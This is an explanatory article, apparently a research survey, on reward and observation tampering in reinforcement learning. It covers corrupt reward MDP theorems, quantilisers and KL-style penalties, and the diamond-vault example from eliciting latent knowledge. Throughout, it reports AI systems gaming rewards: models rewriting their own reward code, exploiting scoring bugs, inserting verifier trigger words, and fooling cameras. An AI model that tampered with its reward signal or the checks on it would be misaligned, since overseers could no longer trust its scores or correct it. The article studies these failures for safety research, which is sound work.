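# Corrupted Reward and Tampered Observations: Reinforcement Learning Theory and the Problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge

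## How an agent's actions can reach the signals that judge it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, robot arms that stack blocks, and language models that write and test software. The designer has to specify only how to score the task, not how to do it. But the score comes from a physical process, such as a camera, a test script or a person pressing a key, and an agent that acts in the same world as that process may be able to change the score without doing the task.

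*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a vault with a diamond on a pedestal. An agent operates the vault's doors, locks and mechanical arms, and a camera films the pedestal. The version here adds a program that the agent can edit. The program scores each frame of the footage, and the agent receives the score. The agent can earn a high score by guarding the diamond, but also by putting a picture of a diamond in front of the camera or editing the program.

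### The task on paper

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$, a full description of whatever matters for what happens next: where the diamond is, which doors are locked, how far the thief has got. The agent picks an action $A_t$, say locking a door. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. The word "Markov" stands for the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: for every state it gives the action to take, or a probability for each action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the $m$ steps of an episode,

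$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(S_1) + R(S_2) + \dots + R(S_m)\right].$$

Many versions also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that early reward counts for more.

In the vault, the agent receives a camera frame, not the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation with a hidden state and an observation $O_t$ that depends on it. A single frame does not show a thief crouching behind the pedestal, so a good policy has to use the history of all observations and actions so far. Agents commonly compress this history into a belief state, such as a probability for each possible state.

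Suppose an alarm has gone off and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the diamond has been stolen. When the pedestal is empty, a glitch makes the camera show a diamond 2% of the time. If the agent then sees a diamond in the frame, the probability of theft falls from 50% to about 2%. But if the agent has hung a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the frame would show a diamond either way, and the probability stays at 50%. A scoring program that uses only the frame gives full marks in both cases.

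In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) regard most of an MDP's assumptions as fairly mild, since time steps can be arbitrarily short and the state can, if necessary, be that of the whole physical universe. They question the assumption that a designer can attach rewards to states so that the agent that receives the most reward has also done the task. In the formalism, $R(S_t)$ goes straight from the state to the agent, but in a physical setup, such as a building with a camera, the reward signal has to pass through intermediate steps to reach the agent.

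### From the diamond to the number

The diamond is on the pedestal, which is a fact about the state. Light from the diamond reaches the camera, which produces a frame. The frame goes to the scoring program, the implemented reward function, which returns 1 if it detects a diamond and 0 otherwise. The program writes this number to memory, where the agent's learning algorithm reads it. Good scoring rules are hard to write by hand, so engineers often train the program on human judgements of footage and keep correcting it afterwards.

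The agent's actions can affect every stage of this route. Throwing a thief out changes the state, and with it the frame and the number, as the owner intended. Putting the picture in front of the camera changes the frame but not the fact. The fake diamonds in an example from Everitt and colleagues do the same, since they are in effect small pictures that the agent tapes to its own camera lens. *Observation tampering* means improperly changing how sensor readings relate to the world, so that reward rests on false information. *Reward function tampering* means editing the scoring program or overwriting its output. It also includes improperly influencing the feedback that trains the program, so an agent that dodges the engineer coming to correct its reward function is tampering too.

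The *true reward* is the reward the designer intends for a situation, and the *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) links the two with a corruption function, which determines the observed reward from the true reward and the state. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

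In an invented example, a thief is certain to come at the start of a ten-step episode, guarding stops him nine times in ten, and each step with the diamond on its pedestal earns a true reward of 1. Guarding then brings an expected 9 in both true and observed reward. Using the picture brings 0 in true reward and 10 in observed reward. Editing the program to return 100 for every frame brings 0 and 1,000. An agent that correctly maximises observed reward therefore ranks guarding last.

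Textbook reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent's actions can never corrupt the signal that specifies its task. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. It holds in an ordinary simulator because the reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel outside the simulated world. The platform they built at DeepMind, also called REALab, has no such channel. The reward exists only as the distance between two blocks in the simulated world, and the agent can push them. Moving one block corrupts the reading temporarily, while moving the other, which is the base the program measures from, corrupts it permanently.

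Kumar and colleagues also separate two roles of reward in an ordinary MDP. Reward as evaluation defines how well the agent has done, and by definition the agent can't influence it. Reward as feedback is what the agent learns from. It has to reach the agent through the world, and sometimes through a person, where the agent's actions can affect it. Their example is a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy and raises the assistant's ratings.

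Ordinary training can teach an agent to interfere with the signals that judge it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy world of squares and blocks in which the agent is meant to score with one block in view of a camera. An ordinary reinforcement learner obstructs the camera and then scores twice. Obstructing the camera increases its reward only if it then scores the second time, so the agent has to learn a plan of several steps.

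Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a text version of an older toy world. The task is to water tomato plants, but a bucket can make every plant look watered. Without any training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 in observed reward but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of plants actually watered. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the reward, so GPT-5-mini's gap is better evidence that the model could change what was observed than that it was inclined to do so.

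Agents now have the capability for serious tampering that, according to Everitt and colleagues, they mostly lacked in 2021. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating, then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model that had not been trained on the cheating tasks never tried to in 100,000 trials. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, described leading models that, without needing a special curriculum, exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task's set-up instead of solving the problem.

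When an agent writes software, much of the process that computes its reward from the state can sit in one folder. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) is a benchmark of machine-learning tasks in which the agent may edit files, including the script that evaluates its work. The benchmark recomputes the result with clean code outside the folder and treats this second result as the true reward, so a mismatch suggests tampering. *Signed RL Environments* (November 2026) describes the same weakness in publicly released training environments, where an agent can edit, wrap or fake the test run that determines its reward.

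Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Reward hacking is a loose term for getting a high score without doing the task, and only some of it is tampering.

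### Tampering and gaming

An agent can collect undeserved reward without tampering with the camera, the program or the engineers. The standard example is a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, but it went round in circles hitting the same blocks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

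In both cases the sensors reported correctly and the reward function ran as written, but it was a bad reward function. The same can happen with the vault. If the program awards a point for every theft the agent stops, the agent can score well by leaving the door open and catching whoever comes in. Language models are also prone to this. When Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on a small boat race, both settled into stepping back and forth over a single reward tile. Their observed reward was about 22 and their hidden reward was near 0, where completing laps would have earned about 50.

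A better reward function cures gaming but does nothing against tampering. An agent could still fool a perfect reward program with a good enough photograph or, if it can edit the program, turn it into a bad one. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that designs which remove the motive to tamper still leave the problem of specifying a good reward function.

Researchers do not agree on terminology. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering as a kind of specification gaming because every specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or preferences in someone's head, and an agent in the real world can reach it. Anthropic uses the terms in the same way. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of reward tampering, but they also describe observation tampering as a special kind of gaming in which false input causes the reward function to give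 the wrong reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases into flawed rewards and exploitable environments, and calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

The line is hardest to draw with cameras. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought the hand had grasped it. The camera was working correctly, as is the vault camera when it shows a picture placed in front of it.

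Everitt and colleagues therefore look at the relation between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world. Normally the footage shows a diamond if there is a diamond on the pedestal, and the picture breaks that relation. Some variation in the relation is harmless, as when the camera turns, so an action counts as tampering only if it pushes the relation outside its intended range. This definition works, but it depends on the designer's intentions. An MDP by itself does not specify which part of the world is the sensor, which part is the reward function, or what anyone meant them to do, so it is not enough to determine whether an action is tampering. Below, "tampering" has the narrower sense of interference with the reward function or with what the sensors convey to it.

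### A theft that the footage does not show

The main component of the vault in the report by Christiano and colleagues is a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecasts look good, and engineers train another model to imitate those judgements, instead of having the vault learn from a stream of reward numbers. A planner then searches through a great many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage this second model rates highly.

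The design doesn't require anyone to understand the actions, which is useful because the vault has too many moving parts for a person to coordinate. It is also dangerous, because some of the action sequences the planner could choose swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and their footage looks as good as that of an honest defence. This is another case of observation tampering. Here the system need not have stumbled on the trick and been rewarded for it, because a search over forecasts can find it before anyone has tried it.

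Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but don't rely on them. Sufficiently complicated plans might defeat all the sensors, and whether they do depends on luck and circumstance. They also think it dangerous for an owner to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts that a camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has hung a picture in front of the camera. The predictor presumably has to keep track of the thief and the picture internally, although neither appears in the forecast footage. A predictor's *latent knowledge* is the information it uses internally that does not appear in its predicted observations.

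The word "knowledge" here does not imply that the predictor has a mind. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain cases, in which the question is about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the predictor correctly forecasts the observable consequences of the answer. Good forecasts are persuasive evidence of latent knowledge when they are right in detail across many elaborate plans. They are weaker evidence if the predictor has only learned that plans of a certain type end in a still image of a diamond, because it may then contain no representation of the theft.

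If people could get at this information, the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan where the answer is no, without having to work out how the trick was done. The report proposes training a *reporter*, a second model that answers such questions from the predictor's internal state. Most of the report is about ways this training can fail.

The theorems about corrupted reward and tampering, by contrast, concern agents specified on paper, with a list of states, a reward function that can be queried, and often a belief state in which each number has a known meaning. Some of these agents provably gain nothing from hanging up the picture. The vault's predictor also has an internal state, but training produced it and nobody has labelled its parts. Do the theorems apply to such a system while its owner cannot find the belief about the diamond that the reward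 should depend on?

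## Corrupt reward MDPs: what observed reward can and cannot reveal

The simplest of these theorems concern an agent that always knows which state it is in and can go wrong only about the reward. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues described this situation with a corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one extra part, the corruption function $C$. If the true reward of state $s$ is $R(s)$, the agent receives the observed reward

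$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s)).$$

The subscript means the distortion can differ from state to state. For the household robot, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower but leaves it unchanged in the kitchen. The model has finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning copes with noisy rewards because random errors cancel out over many visits to a state. A corruption function produces the same error on every visit, so averaging the observed rewards brings the robot no closer to the true reward. If the robot stands in the shower a thousand times, it receives a 1 each time.

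The agent does not know the true reward function or the corruption function, and it may not know the transition probabilities either. It knows only that its environment $\mu$ belongs to some class $\mathcal M$. Its policy can use the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, but true reward never appears in that history. Write $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ for the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in environment $\mu$. The regret of $\pi$ is the shortfall against the best policy for that environment,

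$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu,\pi') - G_t(\mu,\pi),$$

and its worst-case regret is the largest value this takes for any $\mu$ in $\mathcal M$. It is the regret the agent would suffer if an adversary who knew its policy chose the environment.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then, as Everitt and colleagues proved, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is:

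$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mathcal M,\pi) \ge \tfrac12 \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}_t(\mathcal M,\pi').$$

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Take an environment $\mu$ with true reward $R$ and corruption function $C$. Its mirror image $\mu^-$ has the same states, actions and transitions, but the true reward is $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so $1-R(s)$ is always a possible reward too. In the mirror image the agent observes

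$$C^-_s(R^-(s)) = C_s(1-(1-R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),$$

which is exactly what it observes in the original. Every history therefore has the same probability in both environments, and the agent behaves the same way in both.

At each step the two true rewards add up to 1, so over $t$ steps

$$G_t(\mu,\pi) + G_t(\mu^-,\pi) = t.$$

Let $M$ be the highest total true reward that any policy can expect in $\mu$, and $m$ the lowest. The worst policy in $\mu$ is the best one in $\mu^-$, where it earns $t-m$. If $\pi$ earns $G$ in $\mu$, its regret there is $M-G$. In $\mu^-$ it earns $t-G$, so its regret is $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Choose $\mu$ to be the environment where $M-m$ is largest. That gap is the greatest regret any policy can have anywhere in the class, which proves the theorem.

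A case with two states shows the trade-off. The agent can move freely between them, and it observes a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Suppose it spends a fraction $x$ of its time in the first state. If the observed rewards are correct, it earns $x$ per step and the best policy earns 1, so its regret is $1-x$ per step. If the true rewards are the reverse, it earns $1-x$ and its regret is $x$. No other assignment of true rewards gives a higher regret, so its worst-case regret is $\max(x, 1-x)$ per step. This is 1 for an agent that trusts the observed rewards completely ($x=1$) and for one that always does the opposite ($x=0$). It is lowest, at one half, when the agent splits its time evenly.

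More experience does not help, because both explanations fit any history. The household robot's reward reading may be wrong in the shower and right when it bakes cakes, or the other way round. Only an assumption about the corruption can rule out one of the explanations. A similar ambiguity arises in training reporters for a predictor.

The theorem concerns only each policy's worst environment, which may be an absurd one where every sensor reads backwards. In the two-state case, the trusting agent has no regret if the sensors work, so an engineer with good reason to think they do should prefer it to a coin flip. Policies can also differ in worst-case regret by up to a factor of two, and in this case the even split has half the worst-case regret of the others.

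The bound can also understate the worst-case regret. With $n$ states and free movement between them, some state gets at most $1/n$ of the agent's time, and it could be the only one with any true reward. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least $1-1/n$ per step, and an agent that visits all states equally often achieves this minimum. In this sense, as Everitt and colleagues put it, no agent can outperform a random one.

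### Limits on corruption, and a Bayesian agent that still fails

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states. They don't assume that the error in observed reward is small, because all of their examples violate that assumption. In the shower, for instance, the true reward is close to zero but the observed reward is the maximum. The designers guarantee that observed reward is correct in certain *safe* states, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory. All other states are *risky*, and at most $q$ of them are corrupt.

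The paper also assumes an easy environment, which makes its negative result stronger. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and it can stay in any state indefinitely. High true reward is also common. For any threshold $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more.

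An agent that maximises observed reward can still fail badly here, because it will go to a corrupt state if observed reward is highest there. A more careful agent treats observed reward only as evidence. It starts with a prior probability for each environment in the class, updates these probabilities as it observes states and rewards, and maximises expected *true* reward under the updated probabilities. It therefore has no incentive to inflate observed reward, and it avoids a state if it concludes that the high reward observed there is probably false.

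This agent can do just as badly. Suppose there are ten risky states, two of which may be corrupt. The agent visits them all and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, one in each state. It considers corruption unlikely, so it settles in the state with observed reward 1.0. But it would observe the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state with observed reward 0.1 were really worth 1.0. In that case it gets 0.1 per step forever instead of 1.0, an average regret of 0.9. A more suspicious agent might distrust perfect scores and settle in the state with observed reward 0.9, but that reward could be the false one instead. Revisiting the states doesn't help, because the agent observes the same rewards again.

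With $n$ risky states, the average regret in this construction approaches $1-1/n$, or 0.999 for a thousand states. Everitt and colleagues proved that this result holds for any prior that leads the agent to prefer one state to all others after some complete set of readings. Only a few highly uniform priors do not meet this condition.

This is again a worst case. If the agent's prior gives the unlucky environment a probability of one in a million, and that estimate is sound, its expected regret is tiny. But corruption isn't spread randomly across states. In a house, the state where the robot's sensor short-circuits is the one where its readings look best, so a prior that treats faults as rare and scattered will underestimate the chance that the highest reading is a fault. The agent could avoid this problem by getting information about a state from somewhere else, which is the idea behind decoupled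 feedback. Without such information, it can at least avoid relying entirely on one reading.

### Quantilising

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent that chooses at random among its better options instead of taking the best one. Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt reward. Their simplest version explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays.

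How much can it lose? Treat every state as risky, and let $N$ be the number of states with a true reward of at least $\delta$. Because high reward is plentiful, $N \ge (1-\delta)|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. An adversary may corrupt $q$ states. It could make some good states look bad, but as long as $N$ exceeds $q$ it does more harm by making $q$ worthless states look good. The list then has $N+q$ entries, and the chance of picking a good one is

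$$\frac{N}{N+q} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{q}{N} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}.$$

A good state pays at least $\delta$ per step and no policy can earn more than 1, so the long-run regret per step is at most

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

A higher threshold raises the reward from a good pick but shortens the list, which gives the corrupt states a larger share of it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best threshold at $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$. Both factors in the product then equal $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the bound becomes

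$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

The assumption of plentiful reward is about true reward, but the published proof applies it to observed reward. Counting by true reward, as this section does, gives the same bound.

Suppose one of a thousand states is corrupt. The best threshold is about 0.968, and at least 32 states have a true reward that high. In the worst case the agent draws from 33 states, one of which is worthless. The formula bounds its regret at about 0.06, whereas the regret of both the reward maximiser and the Bayesian agent could be close to 1. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are.

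Acting at random protects an agent against corruption in the states a reward maximiser would choose. It would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random, because the highest observed reward would then be as trustworthy as any other. Everitt and colleagues compare randomising to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few.

The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward slightly below 1, and ninety-nine others lead to a single corrupt state whose observed reward is 1. Many learning agents explore by occasionally taking a random action, and such an agent would nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the honest one.

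Everitt and colleagues tested the quantiliser in a small gridworld with 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles had 0.1, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. Each agent had 100 runs of one million steps. The average true reward per step was as follows.

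| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. With four goal tiles, its observed reward of 0.92 was almost the same as the quantilisers', so no one could have distinguished the agents by observed reward alone. The quantilisers' results also varied a great deal between runs, as one would expect from an agent that picks one tile at random and stays on it. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile, for an average true reward of 0.72, and the measured averages are close to that. Two goal tiles should give 0.60, which roughly matches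 the results. One goal tile should give 0.45 at every threshold, but the measured rewards are lower, and at $\delta=0.8$ far lower. Most tiles give almost no reward, so the assumption of plentiful reward does not hold, and the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests the theorem.

Few real tasks let an agent earn reward by standing still, so the random choice has to be among high-scoring policies. This fails if many of those policies collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require each candidate policy to draw its reward from a separate set of supporting states, and make policies with more supporting states more likely to be chosen. The resulting bound is $1-\delta(1-q/|S^\delta|)$, where $S^\delta$ is the set of all supporting states. The bound is weak when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards. The agent also has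 to estimate the value of every fixed policy, so the definition is useful only in theory.

The fraction $q/|S|$ also depends on how one lists the states. If a state of the vault includes the contents of the scoring program, then every state with the original program has a counterpart that differs only in that the program has been edited. As many as half of all states could then be corrupt, and the bound would be 0.91. Yet editing the program is a single act that an honest operator would hardly ever commit. It may make more sense to measure how often ordinary behaviour leads to corrupt states than to count how many exist.

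### Noisy verifiers

Since 2025, much of the new theory on faulty reward has come from the training of language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a mathematics question or writes a program, and a checker called the verifier returns 1 or 0, sometimes wrongly. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that some language models used as judges approve an answer that contains only a colon. In one test, an attacker found a program known to be wrong that still passed the checks for 28.5% of the coding tasks.

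Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed errors that depend only on whether the answer is right. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. Their difference is $J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. The training method they studied samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If $p$ is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer, then in an idealised version of this training

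$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor apart from $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ settles the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the model drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Above zero, noise affects only the speed: by the paper's estimate, a verifier with $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

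This is much more hopeful than the no-free-lunch theorem because it assumes that $J$ is positive. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" while leaving the verifier's outputs unchanged flips the sign of $J$, so the rewards alone cannot distinguish a decent verifier from an inverted one. This is the mirror-image argument again. In practice, people know that a unit test is more likely to pass a correct program than a broken one, which tells them that $J$ is positive.

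Experiments broadly support the theory for random errors. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the reward while training a small language model to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak unit-test reward of 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.851 with 40% of each, where $J$ is only 0.2. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

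There are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. They also point out that slower learning can produce a worse final model if the training budget is fixed, or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Random errors are the easy case because the model can't cause them. A CRMDP's corruption function depends on the state, and the closest equivalent here is an error that depends on what the model writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a verifier for decimal arithmetic. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python".

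With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, and its true accuracy stopped improving at about 64%. With "python" as the trigger, it learned to write code-like text and then make up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The difference depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

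Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's initial error rate did not predict the quality of the model trained with it. They compared a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one with a stricter verifier that accepted inexact answers only if they fell on one side of it. The stricter verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

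False rejections did less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Another added repetitive English words to its answers, which fooled the language detector.

Another experiment replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals, much as an agent might return to a safe state. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to get past most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger. It had learned to combine the trigger with correct answers, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and only the correct one still provided a learning signal.

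Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the most important factor is whether the model can find an error and reproduce it, followed by the error rate. An error rate measured before training can also mislead, because the model's answers change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi know of no theory for exploitable errors comparable to the one for random noise, and suggest starting from corrupt reward theory.

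### Staying close to a trusted policy

The quantiliser described above draws from a plain list of states. A more general quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions a trusted person might take. It sorts these by expected reward, keeps the top fraction $\alpha$ by probability, and draws from that fraction in the original proportions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed formula for this, in which no option becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a human operator of the vault would cover the camera once in 10,000 episodes, a quantiliser that keeps the top tenth does so at most once in 1,000. This limit doesn't depend on how many ways there are to cover the camera, so the problem of counting states no longer arises.

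*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also objects that somebody has to supply the trusted distribution, and that lowering $\alpha$ seems to improve performance until the method fails, perhaps suddenly.

Developers of language models commonly use a softer version, in which they subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained policy and a base policy. KL divergence measures how much evidence an action of the trained policy gives, on average, that it did not come from the base policy. The penalty is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to an action that the base policy would never take.

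However, the base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, not the people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong even with an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours short ones. The imitator must give some weight to the hypothesis that people act normally until some easily described, unprecedented event and maximise reward from then on, because nothing in its data contradicts this. If describing the switch takes an extra 20 bits, the hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. A reward-seeking policy can then follow this hypothesis forever while diverging from the imitator by only about 20 bits in total, however careful the people were. More training data helps only as it comes to include these simple events,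 leaving fewer that have never happened, and this is extremely slow.

A real language model differs from this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in Mixtral, an openly released model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it for the cheerfulness of a simulated student's replies, and limited its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and empty replies reliably received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost none.

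Under the looser of two limits, a language model judge preferred Mixtral's own conversations 89% of the time. Behaviour under even the tighter limit would match that of about one teacher in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that many real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. The result supports the claim that an imitator gives too much weight to simple behaviour, but it does not test the further claim that the best ways to earn reward are simple.

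Their remedy is a cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person gives it, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. At the time, nobody had a practical way to compute the imitator, and the agent may often have to ask for help.

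Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on counting corrupt states. It requires observed and true reward to have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations that the base policy visits. Elsewhere they can differ by any amount. If the trained policy visits only situations that the base policy sometimes visits, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{obs}}}{\sigma_{\text{obs}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

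The $\Delta$s are the improvements over the base policy in true and observed reward per step, and the $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how much the trained policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the trained policy's visiting frequency to the base policy's in each situation, averaged over the trained policy's visits, minus 1.

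If the correlation is 0.8, a policy that concentrates on the better half of what the base policy does, visiting each of those situations twice as often, has a $\chi^2$ of 1. If its observed reward rises by one standard deviation, its true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. A household robot that spends half its time in the shower, where the base policy would spend one step in 10,000, has a $\chi^2$ of about 2,500. The bound then guarantees no increase in true reward unless observed reward rises by more than 30 standard deviations.

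The guarantee depends on which states the policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no penalty on differences between actions can provide such a guarantee, because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different states over many steps. In their simulation of an insulin pump, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step let glucose drift far out of the healthy range. The penalty on visited states worked better than the usual penalty on actions in all four simulations where the two differ. In the tomato-watering world, plain training on observed reward lowered the true reward from the base policy's 5.86 to 2.35, while training with the penalty on visited states raised it to 9.17.

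An agent that stays close to familiar behaviour may also miss good but unfamiliar behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe policy, a reward-hacking policy and a policy trained on true reward in four gridworlds, to test whether any strength of penalty on unusual behaviour would rank the true-reward policy first. In the Rocks and Diamonds world, no strength did so in any of ten runs, and in the tomato world, at most three of ten runs had a strength that did. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only an improvement on the base policy. But the penalty cannot separate the best plan from the hack when both are equally unusual.

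Other work suggests that the choice of penalty matters even more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a KL penalty does not prevent failure if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not extremely rare. Such errors cannot occur in a CRMDP, because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) returns to worst-case reasoning and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward the correlation allows.

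### What a learned predictor lacks

In a CRMDP the agent always knows which state it is in, but it may be wrong about that state's true reward. In the vault, the agent has only footage, and a diamond and a picture of one can look the same on camera. If we treat the frame as the state, a frame that fits both cases would need a true reward of both 1 and 0, so the function $R(s)$ does not exist. If we treat the physical situation as the state, $R(s)$ exists, but the agent cannot tell which state it has reached, and the proofs no longer apply as they stand. Everitt and colleagues listed hidden states and false information about the current state among their open questions in 2017.

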